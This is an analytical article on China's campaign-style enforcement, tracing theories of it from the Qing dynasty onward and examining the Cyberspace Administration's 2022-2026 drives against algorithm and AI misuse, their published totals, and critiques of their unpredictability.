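# Campaign-style enforcement in China and its use on algorithms and AI

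## What campaign-style enforcement is and why the Chinese state uses it

Campaign-style enforcement (*yundongshi zhifa*, 运动式执法) is the Chinese practice of enforcing existing rules through short, intense drives ordered by the central authorities, with long periods of lighter routine enforcement in between. Chinese authorities have run such drives against corruption, organized crime, drug dealing, copyright infringement and pollution. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has run its own since 2016 under the name Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), and some recent ones deal with algorithms and AI. The Chinese word for campaign, *yundong*, also covers the mass political movements of the Mao era, such as the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous push for rapid industrialization that began in 1958. Scholars disagree about how much those movements shaped today's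 regulatory drives.

In *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij defines campaign-style enforcement as a pattern with two phases. For long periods, inspectors make few visits and impose weak sanctions, and the firms they regulate have a strong influence over them. Then, for a short period, inspections multiply, sanctions get tougher, central authorities monitor the local enforcers, and the firms lose influence. A burst of inspections on top of steady enforcement doesn't fit the definition. The chance of an inspection and the size of any penalty both rise during a campaign, even if the law stays the same.

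An early anti-corruption drive shows how campaign-style enforcement works in practice. *China's War on Graft* (van Rooij 2005) recounts that Chinese leaders concluded after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 that corruption had helped to spark them. The country's highest court and its top prosecutors then gave corrupt officials two and a half months to confess in return for lighter punishment. Courts, prosecutors and police coordinated their work, judges opened their courtrooms to the public, and the media publicized model decisions. The drive focused on cases worth more than 10,000 yuan, dealing with 5,167 cases and punishing 7,913 people. Later drives reached more senior officials, including a former deputy provincial governor who was executed in 2000. Over the whole period, the number of major prosecutions rose steadily, but the total number fluctuated and perceived corruption did not fall.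 Van Rooij attributes this to a political choice to pursue visible cases and leave the small ones alone. He may well be right, but an index of perceptions is an unreliable measure here, since a publicized crackdown can itself persuade people that officials are corrupt.

The sociologist Zhou Xueguang uses a wider concept, campaign-style mobilization (运动型治理), which Zhou's *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* (2022) applies to any top-down political drive that suspends bureaucratic routine. It covers enforcement drives, the Great Leap Forward, and the "ideological liberation" of the early reform years, in which Deng Xiaoping's leadership used a campaign to loosen political control. Zhou is also mostly interested in what happens between the top leaders and their own officials, whereas Van Rooij describes what happens between regulators and firms.

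### Zhou's argument and the scare of 1768

Zhou develops the theory using a panic under the Qing dynasty, which the historian Philip Kuhn reconstructed in *Soulstealers* (1990). In March 1768, rumours spread in southern China that unknown travellers were using sorcery to steal people's souls. Local officials investigated the accusations, judged correctly that these were isolated incidents with no political meaning, and found and corrected some coerced confessions. It was harder to decide whether to tell their superiors. An official who reported a baseless scare would look like a poor judge and might cause needless trouble, but if he kept quiet, the emperor might hear the rumours some other way and treat the silence as a cover-up. The emperor already assumed that local officials played down problems.

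The theory starts from the fact that subordinates in every organization know more than their superiors, a problem that China's scale makes much worse. In 1768, one governor-general was responsible for three provinces with more than seventy million people, over twice the population of France. Reports had to pass from county to prefecture to province to throne, and officials at each step had reasons to slant them.

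To explain why the bureaucracy can't correct this by itself, Zhou compares it with the model of bureaucracy drawn up by the German sociologist Max Weber. In Weber's model, rules bind superiors as well as subordinates, and an employee who has followed them can use them as a defence. Chinese officials have much less of that protection. Their careers depend on the personal judgment of their boss, who depends on the next boss up, an arrangement Zhou calls upward accountability. Officials respond by avoiding risk and cultivating patrons. Problems accumulate, and no competitor can take business away from a failing government. Local conditions differ so much that officials need latitude in carrying out policy, but the capital can't easily tell that latitude from disobedience, and inspecting everyone would be too expensive. Zhou draws on transaction-cost economics, which studies what people spend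 on arranging and policing their dealings with one another, to argue that leaders look for another way to organize once routine administration becomes too expensive in this sense.

In 1768 the emperor decided that the sorcery was a disguise for rebellion, and he bombarded the provinces with decrees, rebukes and punishments until officials at every level were focused on the same thing at the same time. Zhou calls this state tight coupling. The need for it also explains why campaigns use slogans and harsh exemplary penalties, which show officials far down the chain that their usual response will not be enough this time.

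In this theory, upward accountability explains both why routine enforcement fails and why mobilization succeeds. An official who depends on a superior's favour hides bad news while the superior's wishes are unclear, and hurries to oblige once they become clear. That hurry also makes campaigns very damaging. Officials who had read the soulstealing cases correctly in the spring abandoned their own judgment and went looking for conspirators. According to Zhou, some officials in campaigns generally use the drive to settle scores or pursue their own interests. The emperor complained that if he was strict in one or two cases that called for it, his officials would all "scurry to be strict". By November it was clear that there was no rebellion. He called off the campaign and punished a few senior officials as scapegoats, and the bureaucracy returned to its ordinary pace.

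Zhou pays too little attention to the fact that the local officials in this case were right. They had used routine procedures to handle a minor scare about as well as anyone could ask, and the campaign turned it into a disaster. "Failure of routine" therefore has to mean failure as the top leaders see it. Zhou comes close to granting this by describing the manufacture of a "political crime" as a step from routine to campaign. If so, the launch of a campaign is good evidence that leaders have lost confidence in their officials, but much weaker evidence that violations have become more common.

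### Triggers and machinery

Zhou lists three situations in which leaders turn to mobilization. The first is a crisis or disaster that routine administration cannot handle. The second is a crisis that exposes faults in the routine itself, which is how Zhou classifies the soulstealing scare. The third is a change in policy that a bureaucracy built for the old policy must be pushed to adopt. It is hard to think of a campaign that would not fit one of these categories, so they are more useful for classifying past campaigns than for predicting new ones.

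Emperors could launch campaigns because people accepted their personal authority. The modern state needs a more stable basis, which Zhou finds in the Communist Party. The Party has taken over the claim to extraordinary leadership, but for an organization rather than a person. Party and government run in parallel. The government has specialized offices for health, transport, energy and other fields, much as in other countries. Party committees cut across those offices and take direct orders from the top. A political and legal commission, for example, leads the whole legal field, whatever office its members come from. The Party also promotes people for loyalty as well as competence, so ordinary offices are staffed with officials who expect to be mobilized. Zhou saw such a mobilization before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In the province where he did fieldwork, the provincial government sent officials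 from its own offices to every township in the areas surrounding Beijing, and county leaders sent theirs to every village, for several months.

Over time, Party bodies have become bureaucratic and government offices have adopted campaign methods to get things done, so a theory about emperors and Party chairmen is also relevant to a regulator with a list of violations to clear. Jasper Habicht's study of China's campaigns against illegal immigration provides some direct evidence for this link. In these campaigns, the police take reports from the public. According to the University of Cologne's *A new book by Jasper Habicht*, those reports also push local police to enforce rules they had been neglecting. The campaigns thus put pressure on officials who fail to enforce the rules as well as on people who break them. Habicht adds that the government understands that its campaigns need legal norms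 behind them, because purely political ones would hurt the economy. Zhou's historical cases would not suggest this condition.

### Rival and additional explanations

The main rival to Zhou's account comes from the sociologist Feng Shizheng, who argued in 2011 that campaigns continue the Communist revolution by other means. *运动型治理机制* (2017), a repost of the article in which Zhou first made the argument in Chinese in 2012, quotes Feng at length. On Feng's account the revolutionaries who took power in 1949 built a state with a mission to remake society, and based its right to rule on an exceptional ability to do so. Such a state launches a campaign when three conditions hold together:

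- It has strong ambitions to transform society, or is under strong pressure to show results.
- It lacks the administrative capacity to get those results through regular, professional channels.
- It has enough arbitrary power to act without society's consent.

No single campaign can last, because other goals replace the original ones and politics overrides expertise. Feng expected campaigns to come intermittently and fade in the long run.

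Zhou agrees with much of this, but objects in *运动型治理机制* to Feng's description of campaigns as uninstitutionalized, because they rely on stable organizations. Zhou also points out that the Qing emperors mobilized in much the same way without a revolution behind them. The Qing comparison is a strong argument about where campaigns came from, but a less persuasive one about how often they happen. Zhou counts 25 political campaigns in the 27 Mao years, based on a list on Wikipedia, and nothing in the Qing examples comes near that rate. The revolution plausibly made campaigns much easier to launch. Elizabeth Perry (2024) finds the same revolutionary inheritance in "work teams", the temporary task forces that higher levels of the party-state send to the grassroots for routine jobs as well as crises. Feng's forecast of decline has held up less well, at least for internet regulation, where the CAC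 has run Qinglang drives every year since 2020.

A more mundane explanation is that the Chinese state is divided into many agencies, and a campaign gets them to work on one thing. Van Rooij notes that campaigns suit a system of government that is authoritarian but increasingly fragmented. Ouyang (2014), in *论基层运动型治理* ("On grassroots campaign-style governance"), describes how this worked in a county in central China. Ouyang's acquaintance at the county tourism bureau kept talking about demolition work, industrial parks and village aid, which had little to do with tourism. The county had declared March 2013 a month of all-out effort on land acquisition and demolition, and every department had to complete its share. A deputy Party secretary commanded the operation from a special headquarters, and the department heads led teams in person.

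Ouyang concludes from this, in disagreement with both Zhou and Feng, that campaigns are an ordinary administrative tool at the grassroots. They mobilize officials but hardly involve the public, and they rely on performance scores that affect pay and promotion, with almost no ideology. They also don't serve citizens especially well. For a beautification drive in 2012, the same county repainted farmhouses along its national highways and altered their roofs to a single style. One township went 60 million yuan into debt over it, and villagers who had wanted irrigation and roads petitioned in protest. Ouyang's evidence is about counties and townships, so it is a weak basis for inferring a national regulator's motives. But the tourism bureau example does seem to show that a campaign doesn't have to be an emergency measure.

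Scarce resources are another reason for campaigns. Tang Huangfeng, whose 2007 study of the "strike hard" anti-crime campaigns Ouyang summarizes, thought campaigns were out of place in a normal society but still a rational choice for a state with few police and judicial resources, because they let it concentrate those resources on the worst problem of the moment. Ren, in *运动式治理与制度建设* ("Campaign-style governance and institution-building"), similarly argues from the history of land-use reform that a country replacing its old institutions cannot wait for the new ones to work, so officials use campaigns to contain problems while they experiment with permanent rules.

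The least flattering explanation comes from research on criminal justice. In 2018 Xi Jinping announced a three-year war on "black societies and evil forces", meaning organized crime and local strongmen. Yin and Mou (2022), in *Centralized Law Enforcement in Contemporary China*, compare it with earlier crackdowns. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Campaign-style law enforcement in China*, use earlier research, official documents and interviews about local policing to examine why the government keeps returning to such drives. Their explanation at the local level is close to Zhou's. Routine policing fails and local officials collude with gangsters, so outsiders have to intervene. At the elite level, they describe campaigns as the product of a long-standing faith in heavy punishment and as moral panics, alarms over some threatening group that elites engineer. On this view a campaign can begin without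 any failure of routine, which fits the events of 1768 rather better than Zhou's own reading does. The harms that Wang and Wang found in the 2018 campaign include serious procedural injustices and damage to the rule of law. Those findings concern criminal suspects, and it is an open question how far they apply to companies facing a regulator.

### Campaigns outside China

"Campaign-style enforcement also exists in the West", van Rooij writes, and the earlier article on *China's War on Graft* compares China's drives with American responses to drugs, crime and terrorism. In both countries, a crisis creates demand for law that produces results quickly, and governments usually respond by giving up some of the formal limits on their own conduct. The countries differ in how much of their enforcement takes this form and in who can stop it. Van Rooij attributes China's continued reliance on campaigns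 at least partly to its legal legacy and authoritarian politics. Feng's third condition also helps explain the difference, since an American crackdown can run into a hostile court or a lost election, while a Chinese one meets few such obstacles until its own costs stop it.

### Three questions about predictability

People who call campaigns unpredictable may have any of three complaints in mind, and a drive can deserve one of them without the others.

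Campaigns against corruption begin unpredictably, bring rapid and harsh punishment, and then gradually fade, according to *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement*. Still, there are some clues to when campaigns will start. Van Rooij observes that some follow a scandal. *论克里斯玛、职业激励与国家运动* ("On charisma, career incentives and state campaigns") finds that local campaigns follow a cycle, because officials who want promotion or another term pick the moment in their tenure when a burst of results will help them most.

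Some campaigns have more predictable targets than others. The anti-corruption drives focused on prominent people and large sums, so a minor official could guess that he would probably be spared. Pollution campaigns are harder to predict. *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* recounts how local governments under pressure have closed polluting sites and then been criticised for acting indiscriminately, which is known in Chinese as "a single cut of the knife" (一刀切). Where officials act that broadly, a good compliance record may not protect a firm.

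The standard that officials will apply is the hardest of the three to know in advance. Zhou points out that "flexible implementation" and "deviation" are often two labels for the same behaviour, and that which one an official gets depends on the political climate. In Zhou's account, the purpose of a campaign is to redraw the limits of acceptable conduct from time to time, which makes them hard to follow. Zhou is writing about officials, but a company that has relied on a regulator's tolerance for years is in much the same position. For what they call a special action (专项行动), Chinese agencies publish a notice with dates and a list of targets, which answers the first two questions fairly well. But a firm can't learn from the notice how much of a listed practice is too much, or whether an inspector would apply the same limit in an ordinary month.

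## The special actions against algorithm and AI abuses, 2022 to 2026

Chinese authorities ran campaigns against internet problems long before they had any rules for algorithms. Cao Longhu's 2013 article *The Campaign-style Governance of China's Internet*, in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, examined three of these "special rectifications". In 2002, after a fire in a Beijing internet café killed 24 people, four agencies ran a two-month campaign targeting internet cafés, and local governments closed more than 80,000 of the country's nearly 200,000. In 2004, fourteen agencies campaigned against pornographic websites for almost four months. In 2009, seven agencies campaigned against "vulgar" content for a little under ten months.

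Cao noted that few scholars had analysed such drives seriously and that many books on internet governance ignored them. Cao read them as campaigns in Feng Shizheng's sense and found the same sequence each time, in which a problem builds up, an incident angers the public, and the government sets up a task force with a plan. Cao argued that a government without elections has to earn support through results, and that news coverage of thousands of closed websites is one way to show them. Cao judged the drives unfavourably because the problems kept coming back. Cao described them as temporary and uninstitutionalized, but observed that the central government was running one almost every year. The CAC later made that repetition official with its annual Qinglang series.

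### The rules behind the drives

The recent drives mostly enforce four sets of standing rules. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"), describe the first two for clients of the law firm Han Kun:

- **Recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022.** Services able to sway public opinion or mobilize people must register their algorithms with the CAC, a step known as filing (备案). Users must be able to turn personalized recommendations off, and platforms may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.
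- **Deep synthesis, January 2023.** These rules cover AI-made voices, faces, images and video. They extend the filing duty to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to the public.
- **Generative AI, August 2023.** A company offering a large language model to the public must first pass a security assessment and complete a filing.
- **Labelling, September 2025.** AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry visible or embedded labels.

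A further set of rules, for chatbots that imitate human personalities, took effect on 15 July 2026, in the middle of that year's drive.

### Two drives on algorithms

The CAC launched its first algorithm drive on 8 April 2022, just over five weeks after the recommendation rules came into force. The full text is in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022). The drive's stated aim was to make algorithm governance normal and regular, which is unusual for a campaign as Cao understood the term. The CAC addressed the notice to the Communist Party's provincial cyberspace offices and set an end date of early December. Companies had to examine their own algorithms, file them, appoint staff to be responsible for them and fix any faults by a deadline. Joint teams led by the CAC would inspect some companies on site, and local offices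 could inspect others. The CAC does not seem to have published any totals for this drive.

The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator ordered the next campaign in a notice dated 12 November 2024 and published on 24 November. The campaign was to end by 14 February 2025. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that it had three stages. Companies inspected themselves until the end of December, officials checked the companies' findings in January, and the results were assessed by mid-February. The targets included feeds that show people more and more of the same thing ("information cocoons"), rigged trending lists, price discrimination against loyal customers, and the use of algorithms to squeeze delivery couriers and other gig workers.

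With the notice came a checklist, which Cai Ming, in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* ("Algorithm compliance and the Qinglang drive"), goes through item by item for the law firm Guantao. Some of the items are very concrete:

- A platform must let new users skip the screen that asks about their interests.
- It must show the same original price for the same product to every user.
- If someone fails to get a coupon, it must give the real reason.
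- It must keep logs of its trending lists, including the time, each entry's rank and the data behind its popularity score.

Other items are looser, such as the requirement that a platform have a mechanism against addiction and "promptly summarize" how well it works. Cai advises keeping full records of how the mechanism operates, since officials may ask to see them.

Investors took the announcement calmly. Fortune (2024) reported that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares, fell 0.3% the next day. Shares in the food-delivery company Meituan fell 3%, which may reflect the announcement's attention to couriers, although one day's trading is weak evidence of this.

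The results became public on 22 May 2025, more than three months after the drive ended. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) reports that the video app Douyin had added a tool that lets users review and adjust their content preferences, and that the social platform Xiaohongshu had added a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. A CAC official conceded that some of the new features worked poorly and that recommended content still fell short of public expectations, and promised regular inspections from then on.

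Other changes went further. Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* ("Platform algorithms move from 'black box' to transparency"), reports that Douyin publicly explained its algorithm for the first time in April 2025, and that Meituan promised to phase out deductions from couriers' pay for late deliveries. It is hard to tell how much of this the drive caused, since Douyin had also faced several public controversies.

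Dou describes the measures that followed the special action as product features that the platforms introduced under pressure, and does not mention a fine. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action*, an entry in a database of regulation, says the CAC "imposed measures" on 22 May, which makes them sound like penalties.

Regulators did penalize some of the same conduct later, outside the drive. In September 2025 the Beijing cyberspace office, under the CAC's guidance, warned the microblogging site Weibo and the video app Kuaishou over trending lists full of celebrity gossip, and ordered them to fix the problem by a deadline. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) adds that the companies had to hold the responsible staff to account.

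### Two drives on AI

On 30 April 2025 the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body that shares its staff and leadership with the CAC, announced a three-month drive against the misuse of AI. Wininger translates the list of targets in *China Launches Special Campaign*. The first phase targeted AI products and the companies behind them under six headings, including models without a filing, "one-click undressing" apps, voice cloning without consent, poorly managed training data and missing labels. The second phase targeted uses of AI under seven headings, which ranged from political rumours and fake accounts to AI fortune-telling.

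The first phase led to some penalties against specific products. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that Shanghai's office penalized three AI applications that had skipped the required process, and Zhejiang's office told app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had no security assessment. The authorities announced national totals for the phase on 20 June, but they do not appear to have announced any for the second phase, which should have ended around the end of July.

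The 2026 drive started on the same date, 30 April, and lasted four months. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) describes a two-phase plan much like the previous year's, with a few new targets. These included data poisoning, which means planting misleading material where AI systems will learn from it. The CAC also targeted what it called "digital swill", AI-made content with muddled logic and harmful values, as Xinhua reported in *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). This time the CAC published totals for both phases.

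The CAC's first-phase announcement, which China.org.cn (2026) carried in full, cites Huawei, Alibaba and the AI developers DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiyu (better known as MiniMax) as examples of good behaviour. Huawei, for instance, had started checking AI apps in its store for filings and labels, and DeepSeek had added software to detect anomalies in its training data. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* confusingly describes an investigation "involving" the five companies, but the announcement does not accuse any of them of a violation.

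### What the counts can show

The table lists the published totals for the two AI drives and three totals that the authorities reported between the end of the 2025 drive and the first days of the 2026 one. The first and last rows come from Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The July 2026 figures come from the CAC's statement. The figures for the period between the drives come from Jiang's *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (2025), TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) and OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

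| Reported | Action | AI products, sites or apps | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | 2025 drive, first phase | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 14 November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures | not given | not given | over 11,000 |
| 13 February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | not given | over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 2 May 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | not given | not given | over 98,000 |
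| 6 July 2026 | 2026 drive, first phase | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | 2026 drive, second phase | over 2,400 (sites and apps only) | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

The number of products rose fourfold from the first phase of one campaign to the first phase of the next, and the numbers of items and accounts rose six- or sevenfold. This could reflect more abuse, more enforcement effort, a wider list of targets or better detection software. It is impossible to tell which from the totals, because they count only what the authorities and platforms did. Measuring whether abuse declined would require sampling what was online before and after a campaign, and the CAC has published no such data.

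The categories are also loose. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai alone had removed 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents by 12 June 2025. If the national figures published eight days later include these, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the content and over three quarters of the products. Platforms in Zhejiang reported intercepting 25.5 million items and user queries, about 26 times the national total for content. Zhejiang's figure presumably includes blocked queries that the national one leaves out, but the announcement contains no explanation.

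Translation can also obscure what penalty was imposed. The CAC's July 2026 statement uses the verb *chuzhi* (处置), roughly "deal with", which does not specify a penalty. In *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), the German edition of China.org.cn reported that the 26,000 accounts "dealt with" had been blocked. Something similar seems to have happened the year before, when Jiang wrote that the authorities had "handled" 3,700 accounts and Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* reported that they had been shut down.

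Totals for the whole Qinglang series depend heavily on which categories the CAC counts. It reported handling 1.34 billion accounts in 2021 and 6.8 million in 2022, a drop far too large to be explained by a cleaner internet. If Cao is right that the drives are partly a display of performance, the CAC also has a reason to prefer categories that give large numbers.

### How well the concept fits

The drives clearly share several features of campaign-style enforcement. The orders come from the centre, through the Party's chain of offices. Each drive has an end date, and the authorities publicize what they have done. The first algorithm drive also fits Zhou's third trigger for mobilization, a new policy that officials have to be pushed to adopt, because the rules it enforced were only weeks old.

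Joint action by several agencies is a less consistent feature. Four agencies ordered the 2024–25 algorithm drive, but official reports of the two AI drives name only the CAC and its Party counterpart. The Next Web reports that the CAC coordinated the 2026 drive with the police ministry and others, but that is still far fewer than the fourteen agencies involved in 2004. Perhaps a specialized regulator with its own local offices has less need to rely on those of other agencies.

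The public also plays a small part. In 2025 Beijing opened a channel for reporting AI misuse, which had handled 26 reports by 20 June. This limited participation is much closer to Ouyang's county campaigns than to a mass movement.

Cao's account of how drives begin fits the AI drives poorly, because they began without a disaster like the café fire. They started on the same date two years running, and China Daily (2025) reported that the CAC had named AI misuse as a priority for the year in February 2025. The 2025 drive also had thirteen headings, most covering several offences, whereas Cao thought that a campaign needs one target, or very few, so that officials can show striking results.

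Van Rooij's definition is the hardest to meet, because it requires weak enforcement between drives as well as tougher penalties during them. For AI content, the table suggests that the authorities stayed active between drives. In one announcement in February 2026, they reported action against 13,421 accounts over missing labels, more than three times the number in the whole first phase of the 2025 drive. The 98,000 accounts reported on 2 May 2026, two days into the new drive, exceed the combined total for both phases of the 2025 drive. It's not clear whether this was routine enforcement or a series of smaller campaigns, since TechNode describes the February action as part of a campaign too.

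The algorithm drives look more like van Rooij's pattern. Almost two years passed between the end of one drive and the start of the next, and unfair price discrimination, which the rules had banned since March 2022, was still a target in November 2024. Weak enforcement between the drives would explain that, but the practice may also be hard to detect.

There is little sign of tougher penalties in either kind of drive. The best-documented result of the 2024–25 action is a set of redesigned features. Across all its internet enforcement in 2025, the CAC's local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Those figures combine the drives with ordinary months, so they can't show whether a company caught during a drive is treated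 more harshly. Talks with the regulator do appear to be far more common than fines.

### When platforms do the enforcing

Zhou's theory is about officials, but the Qinglang drives also rely on platforms. The CAC gives orders to provincial offices, the offices put pressure on platforms, and the platforms remove most of the content and accounts.

Zhou's theory applies to the provincial offices more or less as written. In the 2022 notice, the CAC warned its inspectors not to leak information, favour relatives and friends or manipulate anything behind the scenes, which suggests it did not entirely trust them. In the July 2026 statement, it praised five provincial-level offices by name for their methods, and an ambitious official would want their office to be named next time.

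The CAC does not promote the managers of platforms, but it has other kinds of power over these companies. A company needs the regulator to accept its filings, and it can lose its place in the app stores. However, the company knows far more about its own algorithms than any inspector does, just as a county magistrate knew more about his county than the emperor did. The 2024–25 procedure addressed this gap by having companies inspect themselves and officials then check their answers, but it still depended on companies to report their own faults.

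Some evidence suggests that companies overreact as Zhou's officials did. Cao recounts that during the 2009 drive against vulgar content, the social site Douban deleted Renaissance paintings from a user's album as pornography. Other users protested by putting clothes on famous nudes. Douban's moderators behaved much like the officials who "scurried to be strict" in 1768. But platforms have a reason to hold back that those officials lacked, since deleting too much drives away users and advertisers.

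The larger difference may come after a drive, when officials return to their ordinary pace. A platform that has built a filter or settings page for a drive will often leave it running, because removing it takes effort and invites questions. Enforcement through software should therefore fade less than enforcement through inspections. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, however, because a company can make a filter less sensitive without telling anyone.

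Platforms also pass the pressure on to developers. Xinhua reported that during the second phase of the 2026 drive, the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their standards for developers and rechecked apps they had already approved. A small developer may be affected by a drive only when an app store rejects its app, and may never hear from the CAC directly.

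## The case that campaigns make China's AI rules unpredictable

The case against campaigns is that they make sudden reversals in enforcement likely. Chinese rules on algorithms and AI often set a general duty and leave officials to decide how much is enough. Officials may be lenient in an ordinary month and strict during a campaign, when they also press platforms and app stores to be strict. If an app passes an app store's checks in March and fails them in May, with no change to the app or the written rules, its developer can fairly complain about unpredictability. A company can study the rules closely and still not know how officials will interpret them or how strictly they will enforce them.

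To make their case, critics have to show that obeying the rules doesn't keep a company safe. A company that ignores a clear duty for two years and then gets caught can complain about little besides the timing.

### Vague targets and sudden swings

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, made one version of this case in response to a two-month Qinglang drive in April 2024 against "self-media" (accounts run mostly by members of the public). It called the Qinglang drives a symptom of "movement-style governance", in which leaders force their agendas through from above instead of applying laws in a considered way. Much of its criticism was about how the targets were worded. One heading in 2024 covered online personas that offend public order and morals, which included both people who exaggerate their poverty and people who flaunt their wealth. A drive launched in December 2023 had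 targeted "pallid yellow" content, yellow being Chinese shorthand for indecency, but it was unclear how mild content could be and still count as indecent.

The China Media Project also translated a 2018 essay by Sun Liping, a professor at Tsinghua University, that disappeared from the social platform WeChat within days. Writing about evictions, coal bans and quotas for organized-crime cases, Sun argued that agreements, contracts and official approvals lose their force once a campaign begins, because officials compete to look tougher than one another. For an AI company, the equivalent would be the CAC accepting a filing and then disregarding it. The penalties that officials publicized from the 2025 AI drive don't include such a case, since they went to products that had skipped a required step. Neither piece includes evidence from companies.

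The same criticism partly applies to the target list of the 2025 AI drive, which Wininger translated. A company can easily check whether it has filed its model, but it is much harder to tell whether its content review is "commensurate with the scale of business", as the list required. The second phase also covered AI images of "surreal monsters", and an illustrator would have struggled to tell which images were acceptable.

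In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021) explains why enforcement might swing between extremes. Her account resembles Zhou's but adds the role of companies and the public. While national policy favours innovation, regulators avoid tough action, companies lobby for lenient treatment, and censorship mutes public complaints, until the problem is serious enough for the leaders to step in. Zhang compares this to a controller with only two settings, both extreme. In late 2020, for example, regulators made the financial technology company Ant Group cancel its stock market listing 48 hours before trading was due to start. Courts put few limits on regulators, so regulators risk going too far.

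*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) places AI in the lenient phase. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, buys their products and wants them to compete with American ones, so it is reluctant to enforce rules strictly. Zhang warns that this leniency could let problems build up until they cause accidents. Together, the two articles suggest that a company shouldn't rely on how officials have treated it in lenient years. But for AI this is still a warning rather than a description of what has happened, since neither AI drive followed a crisis.

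### Two-track enforcement of pollution rules

Pollution control provides much better evidence that obeying the rules may not protect a company. For a 2023 study, a researcher interviewed 35 business representatives from across China and examined cases in Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces. Companies complained of arbitrary treatment, but the researcher was initially suspicious of these complaints because Chinese factories had lived with sudden crackdowns for decades. The study therefore used a standard from Max Weber, under which officials act arbitrarily if they upset stable expectations of how they do their job.

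Occasional campaigns passed this test. Inspectors arrived, imposed penalties and left. Factories in northern China used the stoppages to repair equipment, then overproduced to make up for lost time. Companies also accepted routine enforcement, and the more compliant ones welcomed it. Companies objected when officials repeatedly used campaigns and routine enforcement at the same time, on the same companies and for the same conduct. The researcher calls this two-track enforcement.

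One factory in a southern industrial town had survived a campaign that closed large numbers of recycling plants. It was profitable and had invested in pollution-control equipment. Then officials told it to stop production, at first for ten days, later for one week a month, and eventually for two days out of every three. The factory lost orders and struggled to pay for running the equipment, so the campaign made it harder to meet the standards that routine inspectors enforced. The owner was considering a move to Southeast Asia, where enforcement seemed more stable.

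In Jiangsu, officials shut down chemical plants every few months to reduce summer ozone or winter smog, or to clear the skies for a political event. The orders covered whole regions, including plants that met every standard. In 2019, a group of large chemical companies at the European Chamber of Commerce in China protested, pointing out that stopping a furnace suddenly can burn off a huge amount of carbon monoxide, so a plant that obeyed the campaign might break the limits that ordinary inspectors check.

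Ignoring the rules was no safer. After a deadly explosion at a Jiangsu chemical plant in 2019, officials ordered factories to move into industrial parks and warned that they would close a whole park over one major violation. Political connections had once offered some protection, but anti-corruption investigators were now watching local officials closely.

To see whether this was a national pattern, the researcher used the yearbooks of 283 cities for 2009 to 2017 and classified inspections, fines, administrative punishments and factory closures as either campaign-style or routine. All four kinds of campaign action increased from 2015 and rose sharply between 2016 and 2017, even excluding the central government's own inspection drive. From 2015 to 2017, cities with more routine enforcement also tended to have more campaign enforcement, so neither seems to have been replacing the other. In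 all but two years from 2009 to 2017, at least a fifth of the cities recorded both.

The city figures are weaker evidence than the interviews in some ways. They show that both kinds of enforcement happened in the same city in the same year, but only the case studies show them affecting the same companies. Big industrial cities probably have more enforcement of every kind, which might explain some of the correlation. The researcher also defined campaign actions as unpredictable or extra-legal actions taken without prior warning, so a rise in their number can't independently prove that enforcement became less predictable. The argument therefore depends heavily on what companies said.

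The Chinese state combines rules and discretion in other areas without causing the same confusion. Courts mostly apply the law in commercial disputes, while the Party intervenes in cases that affect its interests, so lawyers generally know which to expect. Campaigns to discipline officials have traditionally been brief, with a quiet period afterward. Polluters had no such quiet period and no clear boundary between rule-based and discretionary enforcement.

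AI companies differ from polluters in ways that weaken the comparison. The researcher acknowledges that polluters may be especially sensitive to mixed signals, because they must buy expensive equipment long before they see any benefit. Labeling AI images is presumably much cheaper, although a company that has trained a large model also has a lot to lose.

The regulators also differ, in that city and county officials carry out most pollution enforcement, while the CAC draws up a national list of targets for its AI campaigns. Enforcement of the AI campaigns could still vary by region because regional offices supervise the platforms.

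The most important difference is in the sanctions. The AI equivalent of a regional shutdown would be an order suspending every voice-cloning app, even those that had every speaker's consent. The published accounts of the AI campaigns don't describe anything like that.

### App stores and the privacy campaigns

Campaigns on app privacy are a closer comparison. China's industry ministry, working with the CAC and two other agencies, launched four between October 2019 and February 2023. In autumn 2023, Jing, Li and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on getting apps through these campaigns (*Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, 2025). Their employers had between about 20 and 200,000 staff.

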